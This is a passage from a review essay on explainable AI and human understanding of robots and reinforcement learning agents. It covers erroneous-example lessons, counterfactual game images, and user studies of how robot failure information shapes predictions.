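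McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015), in *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*, repeated the study with 390 pupils and again found that those who corrected errors did better only on the delayed test. Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019), in *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, combined the data from both studies. On the immediate test, the pupils who had corrected errors averaged 67 percent and the others 64 percent, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.14). On the delayed test, the averages were 73 and 68 percent (p < 0.001), a difference of 0.27 standard deviations, which is less than half the difference in the first study.

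The delayed advantage was clear for only one of the four misconceptions the lessons covered, the belief that decimals between 0 and 1 are less than zero. On questions about it, pupils who had corrected errors improved by 15 percentage points and the others by 8. For the belief that longer decimals are larger, the most common misconception at this age, the gains were 20 and 17 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Correcting a common error therefore won't necessarily help more than ordinary practice.

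Richey and colleagues also trained a program to estimate from pupils' clicks and timings how often they were confused or frustrated. It estimated that pupils who corrected errors were confused or frustrated on 34 percent of problems, compared with 25 percent for the others. But the program relied most heavily on the number of wrong attempts, and the lessons with errors had more steps where a pupil could make a wrong attempt. In both groups, the pupils who seemed more confused did worse on the later tests.

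The lessons with errors also took longer and asked for more explanation, with three or four multiple-choice questions per problem instead of one or two. Richey, McLaren and colleagues (2019), in *Confrustion in Learning from Erroneous Examples*, removed one of the extra questions and put the rest into more precise mathematical language. With 174 new pupils, the delayed advantage disappeared. Those who had corrected errors averaged 62 percent and the others 63 percent. The researchers think the new wording was too hard to follow, but they did not compare it directly with the old wording.

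The evidence from other subjects is also mixed. Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025), in *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, combined 177 results from 42 papers and found an average benefit of only 0.136 standard deviations. Learners benefited more when they had to explain the errors or received an explanation than when they did neither. Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues (2020), in *Refuting Misconceptions*, taught fractions to 75 undergraduates, who are closer in age to the people who would supervise a robot, and found no significant advantage.

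Narayan also cites *Learning from errors?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which reports a lasting benefit among medical students learning statistics. It compared students trained to work through erroneous examples with students who had no such training, so it does not show that erroneous examples are better than correct ones.

### Three versions of the same lesson

Narayan taught people about two simulated robots, a taxi that delivers a package and a robot that can ride a skateboard to save energy. Everyone saw the same demonstrations and faced the same practice layouts, which came from Lee and colleagues' curriculum. As in the earlier studies, abstract shapes stood for mud and other features. Only the practice questions differed:

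- The control group drew the path they expected the robot to take.
- The explanation group drew the path and explained their reasoning in a text box.
- The correction group saw a wrong path, explained why it was wrong, then drew the right one and explained that too.

Anyone who drew a wrong path then saw it beside the right one. People in the control group therefore also saw errors, but only their own, and nobody asked them to explain the errors. The study tests the effect of adding somebody else's error to a lesson that already corrects the learner's own errors.

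Narayan picked each wrong path from the answers that Lee and colleagues' participants had given to the same question. If most of the people who got the question wrong had drawn the same path, she used that one. Otherwise she looked for a group of paths that earned the same reward and could have come from the same mistaken belief. If the group made up most of the wrong answers, she could use the most common path in it.

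Designers of decimals lessons use the same method, but their pupils arrive with misconceptions that may have lasted for years. Narayan's participants knew nothing about these robots beforehand, so any mistaken beliefs they had were probably minutes old. Erroneous examples may help less when people have no settled belief to correct.

### A wrong path through the mud

In one practice layout, the taxi's best route to the package avoids a patch of mud. Two of the wrong routes that earlier participants drew went through it. These routes used different squares but took the same number of actions and crossed the same amount of mud, so they earned the same reward. Both follow from the belief that crossing mud lowers the reward by less than two actions do.

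In Lee and colleagues' version of the task, the robot taxi loses 3 points for driving through mud and 1 point for each step, so a two-step detour saves it a point. Someone who thinks the mud penalty is 1.5 points will expect the taxi to drive through and save half a point. That person may understand everything else about the taxi, including that mud is bad, and still draw the wrong path because they have this one penalty wrong.

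Such a path can act as a near miss because it has the same start, package and destination as the right path, and the important difference is a patch of mud in place of two steps. In the vacuum example, the pair of ledges shows how the robot's action changes between two slightly different situations. Here the situation stays the same, and the learner compares what the robot does with what it would not do.

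The wrong path adds nothing for an ideal learner, who compares the robot's real path with every alternative anyway. But people may not think of driving through the mud, or may not notice that it was possible. Showing them the wrong path can help only by giving them a comparison they might otherwise miss.

It also shows only one side of the boundary, so the lesson needs another layout where the tempting mistake is to go too far round.

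Narayan's selection method does not guarantee a near miss either, because it picks paths by how common they are, not by how close they are to the right one. Suppose the most common wrong path cut through mud and also made an unnecessary trip to a recharging station. A learner told only that the path was wrong could attribute the error to either choice, as Winston's program could when given an arch with two faults. Asking the learner for an explanation would not resolve this, though showing the right path might.

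A particular learner might never have drawn a wrong path that many other people drew. Someone who already thinks mud carries a large penalty learns as little from the taxi's wrong turn as the vacuum's owner did from the staircase. Lee and colleagues' closed-loop system could avoid this problem by responding to each person's own mistakes, but Narayan gave everyone the same lesson to stay consistent with earlier studies.

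### Scores on the day and a day later

Narayan recruited 39 people online, with 14 in the control group, 13 in the explanation group and 12 in the correction group. They took a test straight after the lesson, and 30 of them took a second test 24 to 36 hours later. Both tests asked everyone to draw the robot's path in new layouts. She included the delayed test because erroneous examples had often helped classroom pupils only after a delay, although the delay in the decimals studies was a week.

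She found no significant difference between the groups on any measure:

| Measure | Immediate test | Delayed test | Change between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct paths | p = 0.528 | p = 0.873 | p = 0.590 |
| Regret | p = 0.695 | p = 0.927 | p = 0.234 |

Which robot people were predicting mattered much more. Their regret was significantly lower for the taxi than for the skateboard robot in both tests, because the skateboard task involves closer trade-offs.

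The average number of correct paths rose between the tests in the explanation and correction groups and fell in the control group. Regret fell most in the explanation group and rose in the control group. Narayan's abstract presents these results as a sign that wrong paths and explanations improve retention, but the differences were not significant.

The trend also differs from the decimals result, in which pupils who had corrected errors started level with the others and later did better. Narayan's groups differed even less on the delayed test than on the immediate one, which suggests that the explanation and correction groups were catching up. The largest fall in regret was in the explanation group, whose lesson included no wrong paths except the ones they drew themselves.

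Dropout may also have affected these comparisons. Five of the 13 people in the explanation group did not come back, compared with two from each of the other groups. If those five would have forgotten more than the people who returned, the group's retention looks better than it was.

### How large an effect the study could detect

For the change in regret, Narayan's test statistic implies that the type of lesson accounted for about 10 percent of the variation between people. But dividing 30 people into three groups would account for about 7 percent on average even if the type of lesson made no difference.

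Narayan acknowledges that her groups were too small. She estimates that a future study would need at least 20 people per group, based on earlier work on teaching robot policies, or as many as 40, based on classroom research. The classroom figure fits the first decimals study, but detecting a benefit of the size estimated later would take far more people. The table is based on a correction group of 10 and a control group of 12, the numbers who took the delayed test, and an effect counts as detected if p is below 0.05.

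| Source of estimate | Benefit in standard deviations | Chance of detecting it with 10 and 12 people | People needed per group for an 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | 0.62 | 28% | about 40 |
| Both decimals studies combined | 0.27 | 9% | about 215 |
| Alemdag and colleagues | 0.136 | 6% | about 850 |

This experiment probably would not have detected a benefit even if wrong robot paths helped as much as wrong decimals did in the most favourable study. The results are therefore weak evidence for or against a benefit, though they make a very large one unlikely.

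### Separating errors from explanations

A bigger study with the same three groups would still leave some doubt about what caused any improvement. The correction group saw wrong paths and also wrote explanations, so an advantage over the control group could come from either. Comparing it with the explanation group is fairer, but the correction group also wrote a second explanation, about the error. Adding a fourth group that saw the wrong path and corrected it without writing anything would show what the error contributes by itself. Alemdag and colleagues' results suggest that an error contributes less when people don't have to explain it.

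The wrong path also gave people in the correction group a hint. They knew before drawing anything that the most common mistake was wrong, so they were probably less likely to make it and would have had fewer chances to see their own errors beside the right path. The experiment may therefore have replaced some correction of people's own errors with correction of the robot's.

Not everyone used the text boxes as Narayan intended. Some people wrote very little, and a few answers made no sense. Others gave the same explanation for the error and for their own path.

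The 363 explanations give some idea of how people reasoned. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 mostly weighed the costs and rewards of features, as Lee and colleagues' model of learners assumes. Two mostly imitated earlier examples, with typical answers such as "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously". The people who weighed costs and rewards generally predicted better, but each of the other categories contained only one to four people. Narayan also acknowledges that people who are good at predicting robots may simply be inclined to weigh costs and rewards.

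She suggests that wrong paths might suit people who already know about autonomous systems, while novices should see only correct behaviour. Her reason is that erroneous examples in mathematics tend to help pupils with more prior knowledge. Some studies have found this, but Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues point out that in the two decimals studies, pupils with low and high starting scores benefited alike.

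### Ratings of the practice questions

Narayan had expected the correction group to rate its practice questions highest for improving understanding, but the groups' ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.252). Nor did their ratings of how taxing the learning was (p = 0.352), even though two of the groups had much more to write. The question was about learning the "game strategy", and Narayan suspects that people did not count the writing when they answered.

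These results do not clearly show that near misses lower felt understanding or improve prediction. The final tests covered the whole policy, and Narayan did not score layouts near the boundary separately, so an improvement limited to those layouts could have gone unnoticed.

According to Narayan, people gave these ratings because wrong paths often contradicted what they believed, and they experienced the resulting confusion as a loss of understanding. This fits her pilot observation that people often found questions more informative when the questions confirmed their beliefs, but that observation was informal and she gives no figures for it.

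If the observation is right, two people could give opposite ratings to the same question about a wrong path. Someone who already expects the taxi to avoid the mud would rate the question highly because it confirms that belief, despite learning almost nothing from it. A person who would have driven through the mud has the most to learn but may give the question a low rating. A group's average combines these ratings, so a test of Narayan's explanation would have to record each person's expectation before showing them the wrong path.

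## Altered game images that would change an agent's action

A counterfactual state is a changed situation in which the same policy picks a different action. Narayan instead kept the situation fixed and showed people a different behaviour. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) developed the idea of counterfactual states for programs that play video games, called agents, in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. Their method takes a frame from the game and changes it as little as possible until the agent would act differently. In one example from Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots, but it would move right if one of the enemies were missing.

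*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Ms. Pac-Man. The agent does not take the shortest route to a pill in the corner, and a viewer can't tell whether it is avoiding a ghost or has failed to find the route. In an altered frame without the ghost, the agent heads straight for the pill, so it was probably avoiding the ghost.

The original and altered frames form a contrastive pair. If the vacuum backs away from a 3.1 cm ledge, the ideal counterfactual state is a picture of the same ledge at just under 3 cm, which an engineer could find by changing one number. But a game frame has thousands of pixels, and most changes to them produce images that could never appear in the game, so both groups of researchers trained neural networks to draw the altered frames.

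### How the two generators work

In Olson and colleagues' system, an encoder network reduces a frame to 16 numbers, and a generator network redraws the frame from those numbers and the probabilities the agent gives to each action. If the 16 numbers described the frame completely, the generator could redraw it without the probabilities. A third network therefore predicts the probabilities from the 16 numbers, and training adjusts the encoder until those predictions fail. This removes whatever affects the agent's choice from the 16 numbers, so the generator has to restore it from the probabilities.

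To alter a frame, the system needs a realistic set of probabilities that favours the new action, a′. Simply setting a′ to 100 percent can give unrealistic images. The system instead starts from a compressed version of the agent's own internal representation of the frame, z₀, and searches for a nearby point z that minimises

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′))

where π(z, a′) is the probability of the agent taking action a′ at z. The first term keeps z close to the original, and the second falls as a′ becomes more likely. The generator then draws a frame using the probabilities at z.

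Huber and colleagues point out that this training includes no direct check that the finished image would make the agent take the new action. Their method is based on software that turns horses into zebras in photographs. They group frames by the action the agent takes in each, then train a network called StarGAN to translate frames from one group to another. One part of StarGAN generates the new frame, and the other classifies whether it looks real and which action it belongs to. The network must also be able to translate the new frame back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. Unlike the older method, theirs needs only frames and actions, not access to the agent's internal workings.

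Both methods reward an image for making the new action more likely, even after it has become the most likely one, so the resulting image may be well past the point where the action changes. This is like showing the vacuum's owner a 1 cm ledge when a 2.9 cm one would have been more informative.

When Olson and colleagues chose the alternative action that needed the least change to the game image, the new image often looked the same as the old one. For their user study, they instead chose the action that needed the most change.

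### How often the images change the action

Huber and colleagues measure success by validity, the share of altered images that make the agent take the intended action. If N is the number of images and N_T the number that succeed, validity is N_T / N. They compared the two methods on three Ms. Pac-Man agents and two Space Invaders agents, one of which could not see its own ship:

| Agent | Validity, new method | Validity, old method | Pixel values unchanged, new method | Pixel values unchanged, old method |
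|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, usual scoring | 0.59 | 0.28 | 73% | 33% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 0.49 | 0.20 | 70% | 32% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 0.46 | 0.20 | 45% | 32% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 | 0.18 | 97% | 89% |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 0.53 | 0.17 | 96% | 94% |

The new method did better with every agent, but about half of its Ms. Pac-Man images still failed. The Ms. Pac-Man agents choose between five actions, so images that led to a random action would succeed 20 percent of the time, close to the old method's rate. Part of the new method's advantage came from removing duplicate frames and balancing the actions in the training data. Without these steps, validity for the first agent fell from 0.59 to 0.45.

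High validity does not guarantee a useful image. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, retested both generators on three new Ms. Pac-Man agents. Huber and colleagues' method had a validity of 25 to 41 percent. The older one reached 100 percent for two agents and 76 percent for the third, but it produced repeated scenes. A generator could get a perfect score by using one stock picture for each action, and the viewer would learn nothing about the original frame.

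Samadi and colleagues also object to how Huber and colleagues fed their images to the agent. The agent normally sees the four most recent frames, so it can detect movement. The generator draws only the latest frame, so Huber and colleagues copied it four times. Nothing moves between the copies, so an approaching ghost looks the same as one that is leaving.

Another problem is how much the images change. Even the new method altered between 27 and 55 percent of the pixel values in Ms. Pac-Man, although the average change was tiny. Several differences at once are hard to interpret, as with Winston's negative examples, and some may be impossible in the game. The older generator once drew two submarines in a game that has only one, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* criticises a published example in which Ms. Pac-Man is missing.

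### Finding the agent with a blind spot

Olson and colleagues tested whether altered images could help people spot a faulty agent. Sixty people watched a normal Space Invaders agent and one that could not see its own ship. The two had similar average scores, and the fault was hard to spot from watching them play. Participants said which agent they thought was faulty, studied ten altered frames for each agent with the changes highlighted, then answered again.

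Half of the participants saw generated images. In that group, the share who picked the faulty agent rose from 57 to 90 percent, and 60 percent also identified what the agent couldn't see. The other half saw real frames, found by searching 25 million for the closest match in which the agent acted differently. Their share who picked the faulty agent fell from 63 to 47 percent, though this could be chance (p = 0.14), and only 17 percent identified what the agent couldn't see.

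The real frames were often poor matches. Some had an extra alien on the far side of the screen, and others came from a game that had just restarted. Kuhl and colleagues' players also did better with the smallest changes than with realistic alternatives. All 60 of Olson and colleagues' participants said the explanations were useful, including those in the group whose answers did not improve. Several people in that group also said the images confused them, so their usefulness ratings did not reliably show how much they had learned or how clear they found the explanations.

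People could do the task by noticing that the ship never moved in the faulty agent's altered images, without knowing where the agent's action changed. Huber and colleagues point out that this clue works even when the images don't produce the intended action, which may be why a method with such low validity helped so many people.

Olson and colleagues decided against asking people to predict the agent's actions. In an earlier study by Anderson and colleagues, people given explanations of a game-playing agent sometimes did worse than guessing when they predicted its actions.

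### Identifying what Ms. Pac-Man agents were trained to do

Huber and colleagues set a harder task with their three Ms. Pac-Man agents. The first was trained on the game's usual scoring, which gives the most points for eating ghosts that have turned blue. The second got points only for eating power pills, and the third got a point for every step it survived.

The analysis covered 81 people. Thirty saw no counterfactuals, 28 saw images from the old method and 23 saw images from the new one. Everyone saw five frames from each agent's play, selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the agent's action in each frame. People in the counterfactual groups could drag a slider to turn each frame into its altered version. Everyone then chose up to two objects that they thought mattered most to the agent from a list of six, such as ghosts, power pills and cherries. They got a point for choosing the object that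 the agent's reward centred on, as long as they chose nothing else besides Ms. Pac-Man.

Out of 3 points, people averaged 0.80 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the old method and 1.65 with the new one. Scores with the new method were significantly higher than those without counterfactuals (p = 0.001) and those with the old method (p = 0.038). The researchers had expected the old method's images to mislead people and tested only whether scores were lower with them than without counterfactuals, but the average score was higher.

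Even the best group got only a little over half the points. Identifying an agent's goal seems to be hard in general. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), where guessing would have scored 25 percent, people scored 53 percent with the most successful type of explanation and 35 percent with the next best.

People who saw no counterfactuals, by contrast, were more satisfied than those who saw the old method's images, averaging 3.77 versus 3.20 on a five-point scale (p = 0.004). Huber and colleagues had predicted that the new method would satisfy people more than seeing no counterfactuals, but their one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, gave a p-value of 0.996.

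A one-tailed p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as favourable to the prediction if the groups don't really differ. A value below 0.05 would have supported the prediction. A value of 0.996 means that chance alone would almost always produce a more favourable result, so the data strongly contradicted the prediction. The new method probably lowered satisfaction, since a test in the opposite direction would have given a p-value of roughly 0.004. However, the researchers did not report that test, and a test whose direction is chosen after seeing the data gives weaker evidence than one planned in advance.

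This is close to what the claim about near misses predicts. But participants rated their satisfaction, not how well they felt they understood. Also, one group judged only ordinary game frames, while the others also judged computer-drawn images, which some participants complained were full of visual flaws.

The scores don't show what people knew about the boundary either. Someone can correctly say that ghosts matter to an agent without knowing how close a ghost must be before the agent turns round. Many of the captions, which gave the action the agent would supposedly take in each altered frame, were also wrong. If validity was the same in the study as in the earlier tests, the captions were right for about 8 of the 15 images from the new method and 3 of the 15 from the old one. People still scored higher with the old method's images, which suggests that they were looking at which objects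 changed and that the stated action mattered less.

The groups also differed in their attitude to AI, which was most positive among those who saw the new method and least positive among those who saw no counterfactuals. This probably doesn't explain the lower satisfaction, since people who like AI would probably give higher ratings. The exclusion of participants is a bigger concern. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group and dropped seven from the new method's group, two from the old method's and none from the group without counterfactuals. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the altered images, which couldn't apply to the group without counterfactuals, so careless participants may have stayed in that group and lowered its average.

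Knowing more about the agents did not help people choose between them. Participants picked which agent should play for them if they wanted to score more points or to survive longer, and the groups did not differ significantly. The agent trained to survive lasted about nine times as long as the one trained on the usual scoring, but earned less than half the points. Huber and colleagues say people often assume a longer-surviving agent will score more, and recognising that an agent avoids ghosts would not correct this assumption.

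### Predicting actions from situations the agent could reach

Two frames can look almost identical and still be many moves apart. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) therefore searches for a counterfactual by trying sequences of game actions from the current situation, looking for one that leads to a state where the agent would choose the new action. It favours short sequences that the agent is likely to follow and that still work when chance events intervene.

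The researchers tested RACCER in a five-by-five grid where the agent has to shoot a dragon and can chop down trees and walls that block its shot. Every counterfactual RACCER found was valid, compared with 58 percent of those from Huber and colleagues' method, which had been designed for images. But RACCER found no counterfactual in about a quarter of cases, often because a well-trained agent would never take the requested action.

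In the user study, 63 people learned from RACCER's counterfactuals and 58 from counterfactuals made with Huber and colleagues' method. They studied ten situations for each of two agents, then predicted the agent's action in ten new ones without explanations. The RACCER group got 76 percent right and the other group 71 percent (p = 0.0185). The RACCER group also rated its explanations significantly more useful, detailed and complete, though not more trustworthy, reliable or actionable.

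Predictions and ratings therefore improved together, contrary to the claim. Predicting actions in new situations is also a better test of understanding than naming an important object. However, both groups saw counterfactuals, so the study can't show how either method compares with ordinary examples. Gajcin and Dusparic also did not score situations near the boundary separately. As in the Ms. Pac-Man study, better understanding did not help people pick the right agent for a goal. Choosing between two agents, they were right 53 percent of the time with RACCER and 59 percent with the other method, while guessing would give 50 percent.

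### Videos of what would have happened

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, change the agent's action instead of the situation. They make a simulated car take its second-best action, let it drive normally for several more steps, and show the resulting path on the same screen as its actual path. This adapts Amitai and Amir's earlier comparison of two agents to work with one.

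A single unusual action often makes little difference because the car can return to its original course, so the researchers chose moments when the two paths ended in states of very different value. This gives viewers a clear contrast but, like choosing critical states, it can miss the boundary where the agent's behaviour changes.

The two studies used three cars trained to value speed, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane to different degrees. Participants judged which of two things each car valued more. Some also saw bar charts of the car's expected reward of each type for an action. The first study recruited 147 people, showed each of them one type of explanation, and analysed data from 115. The second recruited 50 people and analysed data from 49, who each saw every type except clips without an explanation.

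| What people saw | Correct, first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction from 1 to 7, first study | Satisfaction from 1 to 7, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips without an explanation | 31% | – | 5.40 | – |
| Outcome videos | 42% | 40% | 4.90 | 5.16 |
| Reward charts | 45% | 48% | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| Videos and charts together | 64% | 63% | 5.29 | 5.04 |

People gave significantly more correct answers when they saw videos and charts together than in any other condition. Their ratings of satisfaction and confidence did not differ significantly in either study.

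The results were clearer when people ranked the explanations. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last, even though they had done best with it, and 28 ranked the videos first. The videos were the contrastive part, so this doesn't suggest that people dislike contrasts. The combination gave them more to take in, and it always came last in the session, when some of them may have been tired.

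### Newer studies

Nobody seems to have directly replicated Huber and colleagues' experiment in 2025 or 2026. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study, and it also generated images of situations in which an agent would have acted differently. The agent had to gather ingredients for coffee in a simple game world, but failed because the researchers had moved, blocked or removed something. Participants had to choose which of 16 answers explained the failure.

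All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots of the failure. With each snapshot, 37 of them also saw a generated image of what the agent would have needed to see to act correctly. This group answered correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the other 33. They were also more satisfied with the explanation, trusted the agent more and reported less mental effort, and all three differences were significant.

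Here the contrast made people more accurate and more satisfied, the opposite of what the claim implies. But Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained each agent in a single unchanging world, so the generated images mostly showed the unaltered version of that world, and participants could find the answer by comparing two pictures. The study shows that an altered image can help people diagnose a particular failure, but it did not test whether they could predict what the agent would do elsewhere.

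In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) showed 60 people simulated car crashes. They told everyone which earlier action to change, but told only half what the car should have done instead. People preferred the fuller explanation but were no better at diagnosing new crashes with it. Gajcin and Dusparic ran the study partly because earlier research outside reinforcement learning had found that counterfactuals can give people false confidence.

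Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, observe that researchers had applied counterfactuals for reinforcement learning agents only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. They tested Huber and colleagues' method and RACCER on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing system, where an agent moves bikes between stations. Both methods produced a counterfactual for 99 percent of situations, but 18 percent of the counterfactuals from Huber and colleagues' method were impossible because they broke rules such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. RACCER produced no impossible counterfactuals, but its original form took more than three minutes to generate each one, a long wait for someone who wants to know why a machine has just done something unexpected.

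Driving is the closest this work has come to robots. Samadi and colleagues mainly change the parts of an image that most affect the agent's choice. For instance, their program surrounds a simulated car with other vehicles to make it slow down instead of speeding up. In motorway scenes, at least 99 percent of the program's images produced the intended action, compared with 74 to 78 percent for Huber and colleagues' method, which sometimes moved other cars off the road. Samadi and colleagues did not test the images on people.

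## Telling users how a robot has failed

A failure is something a robot has done, whereas an altered game frame may show a situation that never occurs, and the wrong paths in Narayan's lessons were ones the robot would not choose. If people are learning the concept "tasks this robot can do", every failed attempt is a negative example.

This boundary is especially hard to guess for a robot foundation model, which is a model that controls robots across many tasks. Users can ask for almost anything in ordinary language, including jobs nobody has tried the robot on. According to Epoch AI, developers still fine-tune these models for harder tasks, and no approach yet does those tasks reliably enough for widespread commercial use.

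In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Isaac Sheidlower and colleagues give the example of asking a robot to put a vase on a shelf. Users can leave the robot alone if they know it nearly always succeeds, or stand ready to catch the vase if they know it sometimes drops it.

### Four kinds of information

Sheidlower and colleagues tested four kinds of information. For a request to move a green bottle of tea to the refrigerator door, they were:

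- Estimated success rate: the robot estimates that it will succeed one time in five.
- Estimated failure: it may try to pick up something other than the tea.
- Success rate on a similar task: it has moved a can of soup to the refrigerator in four attempts out of five.
- Failure on a similar task: it grasped the can and then halted.

The researchers used real results for each task from published evaluations as the estimates and presented them as predictions, so they were probably more accurate than a robot's own estimates would be.

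The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who didn't finish or repeatedly failed checks. Of the remaining 101 people, 74 had little or no experience with robots. Everyone considered 16 real tasks, such as stacking cups and pushing down a toaster lever. Each person saw all 16 combinations of the four kinds of information, from none to all four, once each and with a different task each time. After rating what they expected, people watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. The researchers chose the outcome at random, with the chance of success matching the robot's real success rate.

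### Feeling informed and predicting well

Each kind of information made people feel significantly more able to assess the robot before the video, and more likely to say afterwards that they had known enough to predict the outcome. Success rates had noticeably larger effects than failure descriptions. People felt better informed when they saw more kinds of information, but the correlation was modest (0.265), accounting for about 7 percent of the variation in ratings.

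At the end, 79 percent of participants agreed that estimated success rates were useful, and 63 percent agreed that estimated failures were. For similar tasks, 84 percent agreed that success rates were useful, and 71 percent agreed that failures were.

Negative examples therefore don't always make people feel they understand a robot less. But the study compared descriptions of failures with no description, so an extra sentence about a success might have raised the ratings just as much.

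The descriptions also lacked the features that might make a near miss confusing. One said that the robot might fail by "not grasping the orange, leaving it in the bowl". The researchers chose not to speculate about causes, so a reader could not tell whether a smaller orange or a shallower bowl would have made a difference. The failure was not paired with a matched success, and it could have been far from the boundary between success and failure. The description also contradicted very little that people were likely to believe.

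Feeling better informed did not always make people more comfortable. They were more willing to have the robot do a task in their home and to trust it to work alone when its success rate was higher (R² = 0.26 for both), but failure descriptions did not increase either rating.

The researchers inferred people's predictions of the robot's success or failure from whether they agreed that they were confident in it. They counted agreement as a prediction of success and any other answer, including a neutral one, as a prediction of failure. By this measure, only the estimated success rate significantly improved predictions, and people who saw it were right 61.9 percent of the time.

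That is a poor score. The average success rate was about 66 percent, so someone who always predicted success would have done slightly better. Someone who predicted success only when the estimate was above 50 percent would have been right about 76 percent of the time. The scoring method may partly explain the low score, since a cautious person might give a neutral answer about a robot that succeeds 60 percent of the time.

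More people called success rates on similar tasks useful than any other kind of information, but these rates did not significantly improve predictions. The researchers' list of tasks suggests why. Three members of their laboratory had matched the tasks by the skills involved, but the success rates of matched tasks differed by 30 percentage points on average. For example, wiping a cutting board, which the robot did every time, was matched with pushing down a toaster lever, which worked one time in five. Someone who predicted success whenever the similar task had a rate above 50 percent would have been right only 49 percent of the time. Nineteen participants said that the usefulness of these rates depended on how similar the tasks were.

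The study also asked people whether a failure would surprise them and, after the video, whether the robot's behaviour had surprised them. The paper reports no results for either question. Those results could have shown whether unexpected failures affected felt understanding differently from expected ones.

Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, found a similar gap with a robot in daily use. The robot patrolled a geriatric unit for five weeks and alerted staff to hazards such as a patient on the floor. Thirty-one nurses and nursing assistants answered questions about it, such as what it would do after finding a closed door, and rated how sure they were. As they spent more time around the robot, they felt they understood more about topics on which they lacked enough information, but their answers on those topics did not become more accurate. Gebellí and colleagues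 think the robot gave staff too little feedback to correct their mistaken beliefs.

### Watching failures in person

Sheidlower and colleagues also ran a study in a university lobby, where 14 people watched a robot arm repeatedly try to put soup cans on a shelf. The arm usually succeeded, but sometimes it hovered over a can, pushed it into the shelf or dropped it. Most people rated all four kinds of information useful. There were no significant differences between the four, but a group this small could reveal only large differences. Some people wanted to know how much harm a failure could do, and one worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor.

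These people saw the robot succeed and fail at the same task, so they could have looked for what distinguished the successes from the failures, such as the position of the can. But the researchers did not ask them to predict the outcome of the next attempt, so the study can't show whether they noticed a difference.

### Only the best or the worst moments

Seeing only failures can also distort people's idea of what a robot can do. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with three programs that played Frogger. The best player reached level 4.6 on average. Another could see cars from too far away, so it was overcautious on the road and averaged level 2.0. The third had learned to avoid the river so strongly that it never got past the first level.

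The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77, who thought the players were human. They compared 11 ways of choosing clips. Each person saw six of these, always with the three players side by side, and rated whether each player could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. A moment counted as "best" if the program scored it at least as high as every situation that could come next, and as "worst" if the program scored it at least as low as all of them.

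To score the answers, Sequeira and Gervasio compared the pattern of ratings across the three players with the pattern of the players' real results. A score of 0 means the patterns were identical, and 1 means they were as different as possible.

| Clips shown | Error about reaching advanced levels | Error about needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the best moments | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Four of the worst moments | 0.51 | 0.53 |
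| Two of each | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One sequence from a bad moment to a good one | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |

People who saw only the worst moments tended to think that all the players were about equally bad. People who saw only the best moments were worse at judging where the overcautious player needed practice, with an error of 0.47, compared with 0.08 for the worst moments alone and 0.03 for a mixture. But a mixture did not always help. When people judged where the strongest player needed practice, the error was 0.47 with the mixture and 0.01 with the best moments alone.

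People's confidence did not differ significantly between the ways of choosing clips (p = 0.047, where the researchers required p < 0.01). People misled by the worst moments were therefore not noticeably less confident. People were most confident after seeing the single sequence and least confident after seeing the mixture of six kinds, which also led to poor judgements.

The sequence is the closest of these to a contrast, because it shows a player in difficulty and then out of it. People who saw it judged the players fairly accurately and felt confident, which does not fit the claim that contrasts feel less clear. But much else changes between the start and end of a sequence, so it doesn't isolate what got the player out of difficulty. The questions were also about the players' overall ability. Like critical states, the best and worst moments can come from unrelated parts of the game, so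 a balanced selection of them may not show where success turns into failure.

### Acting out a failure

People who watch a robot fail may not know why it failed. If it grips a cup and stops, for example, the cup may be too heavy or the software may have crashed. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) programmed a simulated robot to act out what it was trying to do. Its hand stays on the cup while its elbow rises, as if it were straining to lift the cup.

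The program finds this motion by making other parts of the robot imitate the movement that the hand can't make. If v is the movement of the elbow, shoulder or base, and u is the movement the hand would have made, that part scores

‖v‖ ‖u‖ (cos θ)ᵏ

where θ is the angle between the two movements. The program adds up the scores and chooses the motion with the highest total, after a penalty for abrupt movements. A higher k makes direction matter more than size. The researchers set k to 3, so a movement 30 degrees off course keeps 65 percent of its score and one 60 degrees off keeps 12.5 percent.

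In one study, 120 people watched videos of a robot failing at five impossible tasks, such as opening a locked cabinet and pushing an immovable shelf. Half saw the robot act out the attempt three times. The other half saw the usual method, in which the robot backed away and repeated the failed action three times. Asked to rank four possible goals, 95 percent of those who saw the acted attempt put the right one first, compared with 60 percent of the others. They also ranked the correct cause of the failure higher among five options, at an average of 1.98 compared with 3.02 for the others.

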